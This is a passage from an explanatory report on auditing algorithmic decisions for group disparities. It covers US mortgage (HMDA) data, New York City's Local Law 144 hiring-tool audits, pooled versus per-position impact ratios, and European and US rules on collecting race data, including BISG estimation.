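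The software is not allowed to use race or proxies for it, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, but it did not recommend approval for 14% of Black applicants, compared with 5% of white applicants. When Bhutta and colleagues compared people with the same recommendation, the gap between lenders' denial rates for Black and white applicants fell from 9.1 percentage points to 4.3, and to 2.0 when they also controlled for credit scores, the two ratios, the lender and the other recorded facts. For Hispanic applicants the gap fell from 2.9 points to 0.9. For Asian applicants it rose slightly, from 1.2 to 1.4, because their recorded finances were on average as good as white applicants' or better.

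If unequal treatment caused the entire 2-point residual, it would account for roughly 13,500 denials of Black applicants over the two years. Bhutta and colleagues think the true number is lower and give two reasons.

Among applicants with the same recorded facts, the software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants. Since it cannot take race into account, its recommendations must have been affected by something that HMDA does not record, such as the applicant's cash reserves. Lenders also see those facts and may weigh them more heavily than the software does. This explanation of the lenders' gap is weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the software's unexplained gap for them was close to zero while the lenders' was not.

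The second argument is based on differences between lenders. Bhutta and colleagues measured the strictness of each of the 100 largest lenders by how often it denied white applicants whose recorded facts would have won approval elsewhere. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps. The Black–white gap was 0.7 points in the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points in the strictest third. If Black applicants tend to have smaller cash reserves, lenders that demand large reserves from everyone will have larger gaps without treating anyone differently.

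The paper checks two other explanations for the pattern. It finds no evidence in the recorded facts or the software's recommendations that strict lenders attracted riskier applicants. Among 48 lenders with suitable loan records, borrowers from the stricter ones fell behind on payments less often, which suggests that their standards screened for real risk.

This is good evidence that hidden differences in risk explain part of the residual, but not that they explain all of it. A strict lender denies more people, so a small bias could also affect more of its decisions. If every lender denied Black applicants 20% more often than equally risky white applicants, the gap in percentage points would be widest at the strictest lenders.

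The unexplained gap also varies considerably among lenders. For each of the three minority groups, at least 85 of the 100 lenders had a gap above zero, and at least ten had a gap of 4 points or more. Some of these estimates will be high by chance. Still, an examiner looking for discrimination would start with the lenders that had the largest gaps, whatever the national average. Readers of the public file cannot identify these lenders, because a large gap there may simply reflect applicants' low credit scores.

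Bhutta and colleagues also asked only whether lenders treated people with the same risk factors differently because of race, not whether each factor was a good reason to deny a loan. They note that lenders often add requirements beyond those of the government programmes, and that these may be hard to justify when the government carries most of the risk.

### Prices and algorithmic lenders

Lenders can also treat approved applicants unequally by charging some of them more. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found a way to test for this without knowing everything about a borrower's risk. When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac takes on a loan's credit risk, it charges the lender a fee that depends mainly on the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. The lender therefore pays the same rate for credit risk on two borrowers in the same part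 of the fee schedule, so a difference in their interest rates cannot be payment for that risk.

Bartlett and colleagues matched Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) records with commercial loan data. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than equally risky white borrowers, costing them more than $450 million a year.

The interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price, however. Borrowers can pay the lender an upfront charge, known as discount points, for a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, found racial gaps in the rates on FHA-insured loans, but differences in points offset them because some minority borrowers paid a higher rate and less upfront.

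In the later paper, Bhutta and colleagues examined both interest rates and upfront fees for about 800,000 loans from 2018 and 2019. Black borrowers' rates were 0.10 percentage points higher than white borrowers' before controls and 0.01 points higher after them. For Hispanic borrowers, the difference fell from 0.12 points to 0.02. After controls, upfront fees on a $250,000 loan were also higher, by about $50 for Black borrowers and $100 for Hispanic borrowers, so lower fees did not offset the higher rates in this sample. Both gaps were small, and the rate gap added one or two dollars a month in interest on a loan of that size.

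Fintech lenders take applications online and process them largely by software, so their staff rarely meet applicants. The evidence is mixed on whether this reduces disparities between groups. Bartlett and colleagues found that fintech lenders' rate gaps on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were similar to other lenders'. On FHA loans, fintech lenders' gaps were smaller for some periods and types of loan.

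Fintech lenders show no clear advantage in denials either. On home-purchase loans of the kind Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, Bhutta and colleagues put the unexplained Black–white gap at 2.3 percentage points for fintech lenders and 1.6 for other nonbank lenders. But fintech lenders also denied a larger share of applicants of every race, 9.0% overall against 5.3%. Relative to the overall denial rate, their gap was if anything slightly smaller.

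Bhutta and colleagues take the fintech result as a sign that biased human judgement does not drive the gaps. The result is some evidence for that, but a lender's own automated rules could also disadvantage a group, and HMDA data do not include those rules.

### What the records leave out

HMDA data begin with an application, but many borrowers first contact a lender informally. A loan officer who checks their credit may advise them not to apply, and others never get a reply. Bhutta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hanson and colleagues in which lenders were less likely to respond to enquiries from minority customers. This difference would make a lender's denial gap look smaller, because the data omit people who never apply.

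Bhutta and colleagues looked for such discouragement by comparing credit checks with applications in mid-2020, when many homeowners were refinancing. At lower credit scores, Black homeowners were somewhat more likely than white homeowners to apply after a credit check, while Hispanic homeowners were less likely than white homeowners to apply at every score level. This is some evidence against large-scale discouragement of Black borrowers. However, the credit-check data cover only people who already had a mortgage, and first-time buyers are probably easier to discourage.

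The file also lacks any measure of how well lenders serve the people they approve. In a federal survey of recent borrowers, 21% had to redo paperwork because of processing delays, and Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to have done so than similar white borrowers. Poor service may also affect denials. Lenders attributed much of the unexplained gap to incomplete applications or unverifiable information, and a helpful loan officer might have resolved some of these problems.

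The file also doesn't include the reasons for a model's score. Even the confidential version contains only the software's recommendation. Fannie Mae publishes a list of the factors its system uses, including late payments, cash reserves and length of credit history, but not the formula. A federal regulator reviews the system for fair-lending compliance every quarter, but outsiders cannot check how much each factor contributes to the gap between 14% and 5%.

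A race-blind model can still be less accurate for some groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority applicants, partly because their credit histories contain less information. When an imprecise score causes a denial, a regression that controls for credit score will treat the denial as explained by the score.

Race is often missing from the data. About 1.2 million of the nine million applications in the main sample had no race recorded, and lenders denied 15% of them, above the overall rate of 10%. Demographic details are missing more often when one lender buys loans from another, because CFPB guidance lets the buyer leave them out. According to NCRC, 12% of new loans in 2023 lacked those details, compared with more than 90% of purchased loans.

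### Who uses the data, and whether reporting changed lending

Journalists have used HMDA data since before it included race. In 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* combined the tract figures with census data and reported that local banks and savings institutions made about five times as many loans in white neighbourhoods as in Black neighbourhoods of similar income. The series helped persuade Congress to expand the law the following year. It also led the Justice Department to look into lending in the Atlanta area, where it used the files of one lender, Decatur Federal, to investigate it. Decatur Federal settled a discrimination case in 1992.

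More recent data allow reporters to examine a single company. In 2022 Bloomberg News reported that Wells Fargo had approved 47% of Black homeowners who applied to refinance in 2020 and 72% of white homeowners, an impact ratio of 0.65. The bank said that other credit factors explained the difference. Readers could not check this explanation against the public file, for the same reason they could not settle the dispute over The Markup's figures.

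Community groups use the data mostly locally. They compare a bank's lending in poorer or minority neighbourhoods with that of its competitors, and raise the results with the bank or its regulators. Regulators use the fuller version of the data to choose lenders for closer examination. According to the CFPB, the law's official purposes still include helping to determine whether lenders serve their communities' housing needs, along with detecting discrimination and guiding public investment.

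There is much less evidence that reporting has changed what lenders do. The unexplained gap was about 8 percentage points in the Boston study and is now 2 or less, and Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall to better compliance with fair-lending law. But publication was only one of several pressures on lenders in those years, as underwriting software replaced much of the loan officer's discretion and regulators brought discrimination cases. The Boston figure also comes from one metropolitan area and combines Black and Hispanic applicants.

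A better test would compare lenders just above a reporting threshold with those just below it. But lenders below the threshold do not report, so the file does not contain their denial rates by race. A researcher would need outcome data from another source.

The CFPB's *Request for Information Regarding the HMDA Rule Assessment* (2021), issued for a review of the agency's own rule, also acknowledged that the benefits of the new data might be hard to quantify. NCRC, which wants to keep the data, quotes the CFPB's 2023 review as putting the ongoing cost per application at $0.47 for large lenders, $11 for mid-sized ones and $42 for small ones. The total was about $67 million in 2018. The same review found no evidence that reporting had driven lenders out of the mortgage market.

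### Proposals to collect less

The cost to small lenders is the main argument for narrowing the law. The CFPB's annual adjustment exempts banks with assets of $59 million or less from collecting data in 2026. In March 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14393, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), which directs the CFPB to consider raising that threshold for smaller banks, excluding enquiries from the data, and changing disclosures to protect privacy and reduce the burden on lenders. The order doesn't specify a new threshold, but elsewhere it defines smaller banks as those with assets below $100 billion.

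The order would change what lenders report only if the CFPB proposed and adopted an amended rule. Excluding enquiries would not fill the existing gap in reporting on people whom lenders discourage before they apply.

Lenders can also be exempt because they make few loans. NCRC estimates that a threshold of 50 loans would exempt a quarter of the lenders that reported in 2024, and a threshold of 200 would exempt almost half. The lower threshold would hardly change national statistics, because the roughly 1,200 lenders it exempted would each make fewer than 50 loans a year, or at most 60,000 in total. But the public would no longer have data on those lenders, even in towns where one of them is the main source of mortgages.

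In 2020 the CFPB raised the reporting threshold for ordinary mortgages from 25 loans a year to 100. NCRC and others sued, and in 2022 federal judge Beryl Howell ruled against the increase. By NCRC's account, Howell reasoned that the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act exists to ensure that individual lenders comply with their obligations. On that reading, data that represent the national market well can still fail to serve the law's purpose if they leave out individual lenders.

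A new reporting duty can take years to produce any figures, as it has in small-business lending. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to report credit applications from small, women-owned and minority-owned businesses to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB adopted its first rule in 2023, thirteen years after Congress passed the law. That rule applied to lenders making at least 100 covered loans a year.

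In November 2025 the CFPB proposed raising the threshold to 1,000 loans a year (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Section 1071 Rule Proposed Amendments*, 2025). It also proposed dropping several items that the statute does not require, according to Cooley's *CFPB Seeks to Narrow Section 1071 Rule*. The final rule took effect on 30 June 2026 and gives all covered lenders until 1 January 2028 to comply, according to Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. The proposal had the same compliance date and set the first filing deadline at 1 June 2029, almost nineteen years after Congress ordered the collection.

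## Hiring audits in New York City

Under New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, readers see only a summary table and cannot recover what it leaves out. By contrast, anyone who doubts a published figure about mortgage lending can calculate another one from the individual applications. Local Law 144 is therefore a demanding test of the second premise, that published figures retain evidence of unfair decisions.

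### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions. It covers only jobs linked to an office in the city, including jobs worked part-time at that office or fully remotely. The tool must use statistics, machine learning or AI to produce a score, category or recommendation, and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement.

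The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that last phrase narrowly in its 2023 rules. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law also does not cover software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied.

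A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Enforcement began in July 2023.

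If the tool advances or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor then uses that rate to calculate each group's impact ratio. A full audit has 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the fourteen combinations of the two.

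The scoring rate can miss a gap entirely because few employers set their cut-off at the median. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups take a scored test, and 50 from each group score in the top half, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 come from one group and 5 from the other, the ratio at the real cut-off is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33.

Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records of real applicants whom the tool has assessed. They may pool records from several employers, even if those employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Auditors may use test data instead if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the city leaves them to interpret. The city's only requirement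 for test data is an explanation of where it came from.

Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they report its size and its selection or scoring rate. In a category that small, a single selection can change the ratio a lot. In the city's worked example, which covers 2,571 applicants to several employers, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79 relative to white men. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

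Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit reports a ratio of 0.30 may keep using the tool under that law, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

### Who publishes an audit

Few employers published the required audit reports or notices in the first months. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for these documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

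A missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report where the students did not find it. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private because of the legal risk. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they cannot tell how many of the rest are breaking the law. Under the definition, two employers could rent the same model from the same vendor, and only the one that gave its scores more weight than any other criterion would have to publish an audit.

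Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer that ignored the law every day for a year would owe at most $547,500. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published table with a low ratio might help someone bring one. Employers with poor results therefore have the most reason not to publish them, which may be why nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8.

By September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies that had posted audits, though two had since taken them down, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The city told the news service it had received no complaints about the law. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who do not know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

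In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. According to the Comptroller's newsletter *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025), the department had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had also received only two complaints in two years. These figures appear in *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post by an IT services firm. The violations are only potential because an employer's duties depend on how much weight it gives the software, which is rarely clear from the employer's website.

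The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, and they advise employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells hiring audits, so it benefits if employers take that advice.

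There are other signs that the department is becoming more active. In November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), told clients to expect "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. But the department enforces many other consumer and workplace laws, so more money and staff may not produce more cases about hiring software.

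### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of the audits themselves. The city keeps no public register of audits, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for them on employers' careers pages, in job advertisements, on auditors' websites and through search engines. Finding one audit on an auditor's site often led them to others. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies.

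Researchers found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024, containing 116 audits if each combination of tool and job is counted separately. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted a report. An employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, or the date the employer began using the tool in 86%. The law requires employers to publish the date but not the job.

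About three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data; the type of data was unclear in the rest. Some of the test data could not have revealed bias. In certain audits, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which favours no group except by chance, so the resulting ratios did not reflect how the hiring tool treated applicants. Other test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

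Audits based on historical data did not always show which employers' applicants they covered. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue contained some identical results, which Gerchick and colleagues call silent duplicates. DCI Consulting Group conducted every audit with silent duplicates. Pooled data is a plausible cause, because the rules allow several employers to rely on one analysis, but the reports did not explain the overlap. Someone applying to JetBlue therefore could not tell how many of the people in the table had applied there.

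Of the audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. The others showed no clear pattern.

Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance. Suppose a tool selects applicants at random with a probability of one half, and each of the fourteen combinations of race and sex has 30 applicants. The lowest selection rate would typically be about 35% and the highest about 65%, for an impact ratio of just over 0.5. The law compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate and does not require a significance test, so an audit with many small groups will usually contain a low ratio even if the tool is fair.

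Auditors did not all calculate the ratios the same way. The city defines the ratio as a group's rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had chosen a different group as the benchmark. One auditor also declared that tools had "passed", including some for which the race or sex of most applicants was unknown.

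### Applicants whose group is unknown

Most applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for at least some applicants. The city does not allow auditors to infer the missing information, for instance by guessing race from names. Auditors must report how many people they left out, which is enough to work out how far the published ratio could be wrong.

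Gerchick and colleagues take a group with a known number of applicants and assume that all the unknown applicants belong to it. If the tool rejected every one of them, the group's true selection rate is as low as it could be. If it selected every one, the rate is as high as it could be. With x for the number of unknown applicants, the bounds are:

selected / (known + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (known + x)

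Suppose the tool selected 50 of a group's 100 known applicants, the highest selection rate for any group was 0.60, and 40 applicants did not state their group. The published impact ratio is 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Depending on how many of the 40 belong to this group and were selected, the group's actual selection rate could be as low as 50/140 = 0.36 or as high as 90/140 = 0.64. If the highest rate stays at 0.60, the impact ratio could be between 0.60 and 1.07. A ratio above 1 means this group would itself have had the highest rate.

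The result would change if just five of the 40 were rejected members of this group and the other 35 belonged to other groups and left the top rate unchanged. The ratio would then be 0.79.

When Gerchick and colleagues applied these bounds to audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure overstates the likely error, because the missing applicants will rarely all come from one group. It dropped to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. That assumption may be too generous, since people who expect discrimination could be more reluctant to state their race.

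Auditors could narrow the range without asking applicants to reveal anything more by also publishing the selection rate of the unknown applicants, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Suppose the tool selected 20 of the 40. The group's lowest possible rate is then 50/120 = 0.42, if it includes all 20 rejected unknown applicants and none of the selected ones. Its highest is 70/120 = 0.58, if it includes all 20 selected and none of the rejected. The impact ratio must now lie between 0.69 and 0.97. This range still includes 0.80, but it is only a little more than half as wide as before.

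### How pooling hides a gap

Even complete information about every applicant would not help if the auditor combined results from jobs in which the tool behaved differently, as it might if a vendor's software screened applicants for both warehouse and finance jobs.

| Jobs | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 140 of 200 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.86 |
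| Finance | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 170 of 300 (57%) | 170 of 300 (57%) | 1.00 |

The published ratio would be 1.0, indicating parity, despite the large gap in the finance jobs, because white applicants' disadvantage in the warehouse jobs offsets Black applicants' disadvantage in finance. That offset does not help a Black applicant whom the software rejected for a finance job.

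The pooled ratio would have been above the threshold even without the opposite gap at the warehouse. If the warehouse had selected 65% of each group, the pooled rates would have been 53% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.89. The warehouse had more applicants than finance, so including them would have diluted the gap in finance.

Separating the jobs makes the numbers smaller, however, and small numbers produce gaps by chance. The usual safeguard is a significance test, which compares the gap with the amount of random variation that one would expect if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection. In the formula below, s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined:

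z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

For the finance jobs, p is 80/200 = 0.40 and z is 0.20 / 0.069 = 2.9. Statisticians conventionally treat a gap as significant if z is at least 1.96, because a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance only about 5% of the time. The finance gap is statistically significant and its ratio is below 0.8, so it counts as adverse impact on both standards. If each group had only 20 applicants, with 6 selected from one and 10 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.60, but z would fall to 1.3 and an auditor could not rule out chance.

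### Four million applications to one vendor's clients

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice. It uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor had no power to veto or edit the research. The applications date from December 2018 to December 2022, before New York began enforcing its law.

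The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random profiles in its database. The model recommends applicants who resemble those employees. Recruiters are unlikely to consider applicants it does not recommend.

Researchers from pymetrics had pooled all the applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues reproduced that result. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, and the ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants were higher. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

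Testing 772 positions also produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 39 positions even if every model were fair. Requiring a ratio below 0.8 removes some of these false alarms, but not those at positions with few applicants, where gaps due to chance are large.

Bommasani and colleagues used a standard remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Each test has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The analyst then finds the last p-value within its limit and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant.

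For example, five positions might have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, with corresponding limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first four would count as significant without the correction because they are below 0.05, but only the first three count with it because the last two exceed their limits. The procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%, and it is less strict than methods meant to avoid even one false alarm.

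| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 | 0.8% |

After the correction, 10.6% of the tested positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received more than a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most successful group in each of those positions, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The corresponding number for Asian applicants was 29,320. Pooling the results hid these gaps mainly by averaging them with results from positions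 that had smaller gaps or none. Offsetting played little part, because very few positions showed adverse impact on white applicants.

An audit that grouped positions by broad occupation, such as sales or management, would still have missed most of the affected positions. The average ratio was above 0.8 for every group in every occupational category except architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

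A significance test detects a given gap more easily when there are more applicants, so the positions it identifies tend to be large. The contrast between 10.6% of positions and 25.9% of applications therefore does not necessarily mean that the models treated Black applicants worse in popular jobs. The test may have missed gaps in smaller positions. The analysis also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and about 60% of all applicants had not stated theirs. For these reasons, Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the total.

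Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on what the reader wants to do. A journalist who plans to name employers should use the 82 positions, since some of the 136 are probably false alarms. A regulator deciding which employers to question can reasonably start from all 136, because a false alarm would lead only to one unnecessary enquiry.

These figures do not prove that the models were unlawful. An employer can defend a selection procedure with adverse impact by showing that it is job-related, and the data did not include job performance after hiring. The data also left out employers' final decisions, so the figures describe the software's recommendations, not who got the jobs. A game-based system may also differ from the résumé screening that other vendors sell.

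The study does give strong evidence against pooled audits. The company says it works to remove group differences from each model before clients use it, and outside researchers it funded found such constraints in the seven models they inspected. The problem appeared only in the figures for individual positions, after a pre-release check and a pooled total had both looked reassuring. Yet the city's own example audit combines a vendor's data from several employers in one table. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position.

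Publishing 23 ratios for each of 1,746 positions would produce a long document in which many groups are tiny. An auditor could instead test each position privately and publish how many it tested, how many showed adverse impact, and what share of each group's applications went to those positions. The last four columns of the table above give these figures for a whole vendor in four rows. Readers would have to trust the auditor's calculations, as they already do with a pooled ratio.

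### Gaps that appear only when tools are combined

An employer may use one tool to read résumés and another to score recorded interviews. Local Law 144 requires an audit of each tool, but not of the whole process. If applicants must pass three stages, and each has an impact ratio of 0.90 among the people who reach it, the overall ratio is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.73. Every audit would report a ratio above the 0.80 threshold even though the overall ratio is below it. The federal Uniform Guidelines start from the overall result, which they call the "bottom line", so an investigator following them would notice the disparity.

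Two tools can also produce a gap together when neither has one alone. Suppose each tool passes 50 of 100 applicants in each group, so each has an impact ratio of 1.0, and the employer interviews only people who pass both. In group A, the tools pass the same 50 people. In group B, only 25 people pass both. The employer then interviews 50% of group A and 25% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.50. An auditor could find this only by linking the two tools' decisions about the same applicants.

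Group figures also cannot show how often the same person fails every screening. In the pymetrics records, 4% of the people who applied to ten positions that used the company's models were not recommended for any of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Part of the reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar models repeatedly score the same performance.

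Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejections were no more concentrated on particular applicants than they would be if employers decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured whether employers called applicants back. Still, it suggests that relying on a single vendor can turn one poor result into many rejections. Each employer's impact ratios could look acceptable even then, since no employer sees what the others decided.

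### Why other states prefer notices

Other states have been slow to require published tables like New York's. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions relies on notices to the people affected. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in hiring and other employment decisions.

New York's experience offers some reasons for that choice. As Wright and colleagues point out, employers there face conflicting pressures, because a table they publish to comply with the city's law could lead to a discrimination claim under federal law. No federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish one. A notice is much less risky because it discloses that an employer uses software, but not whom the software rejects. Requiring only a notice also means legislators don't have to decide which data, comparison groups and cut-offs an auditor should use.

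Notices have not been easier to enforce, though. New York also requires these, but students working with Wright and colleagues found even fewer notices than audits. Some employers may have sent their notices by email or post. An employer can avoid either duty by deciding that its software falls outside the law.

A notice is also of limited use to applicants. New York lets them ask for another selection process but does not require employers to offer one, so the only sure way to avoid the software is not to apply. Rejected applicants still cannot tell whether the tool rejects their group more often than others. Even a flawed table of selection rates gives them some initial evidence about that.

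## Privacy and the collection of group data

New York's hiring audits and the US mortgage data both depend on records of each applicant's race or sex. Many organisations don't have this information, in some cases because the law forbids them to record it. Collecting it creates one privacy problem, and publishing results creates another because a detailed figure can show what happened to a particular person. The third premise, that organisations can publish subgroup figures without exposing individuals, is true only if they can deal with both problems.

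### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A European bank can therefore compare its approval rates for men and women much more easily than its rates for ethnic groups. One exception is explicit consent, but people who refuse it are missing from the figures. Another covers processing for reasons of substantial public interest that EU or national law specifically provides for.

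The AI Act allows sensitive personal data to be used to detect and correct bias. This provision originally covered only the companies that develop high-risk systems (providers), not those that use them (deployers). The limit was awkward for outcome figures because a bank that buys a credit model knows whom it rejected, but the model's developer often does not.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the limit in July 2026. A new Article 4a extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. According to the preamble, deployers can also cause bias, and scoring tools for public permits and licences can shut some groups out of public services.

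The negotiations over this exception mainly concerned how strong an organisation's need for the data had to be. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the requirement that such processing be "strictly necessary", according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* reports that Parliament reinstated that standard. The final text includes it.

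The organisation must also show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, document why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. It may not pass them to other parties or let other parties see them.

A bank could use Article 4a to calculate approval rates by ethnicity, and the article does not stop it from publishing the totals. Read literally, though, the article would not let the bank show the underlying records to an outside auditor, and the deletion rule could make an old figure impossible to recheck. The wider exception does not require anyone to look for bias. It already applies, well before the Act's postponed duties for high-risk uses take effect.

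A separate proposal on data rules could loosen data protection further. EU governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), but that position was not yet law.

Permission to use ethnic data is of little help where none has been collected. France and many other European countries have a policy of not collecting racial statistics, according to *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026). An employer there has no official categories to put on a form and no census figures to compare its results with. Some researchers in France have used parents' country of origin as a substitute.

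### Why many American firms hold no race data

US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but generally bars them from asking about race when someone applies for credit other than a mortgage. For example, a bank that must record the race of its mortgage applicants usually cannot ask people who want a car loan. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this restriction has pushed regulators towards estimating race.

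Outside credit, many companies have never asked customers which demographic groups they belong to. A customer who books a room or opens a social media account would probably find the question odd. Some firms may also prefer not to collect the data, since a recorded gap in outcomes between groups could become evidence against them.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

The standard American substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two facts that most firms already hold. The Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and of the people living in each area. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is

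P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. The denominator sums over all the groups so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. One of them lives in an area that is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 0.5 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname share by the area share for each group gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Black and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for white, so the probability that this person is Black is 0.8 / 1.1, or 73%. If someone with the same surname lives where the area shares are 0.2 and 1 in 10,000, the products are 0.08 and 0.6, and the probability is 0.08 / 0.68, or 12%.

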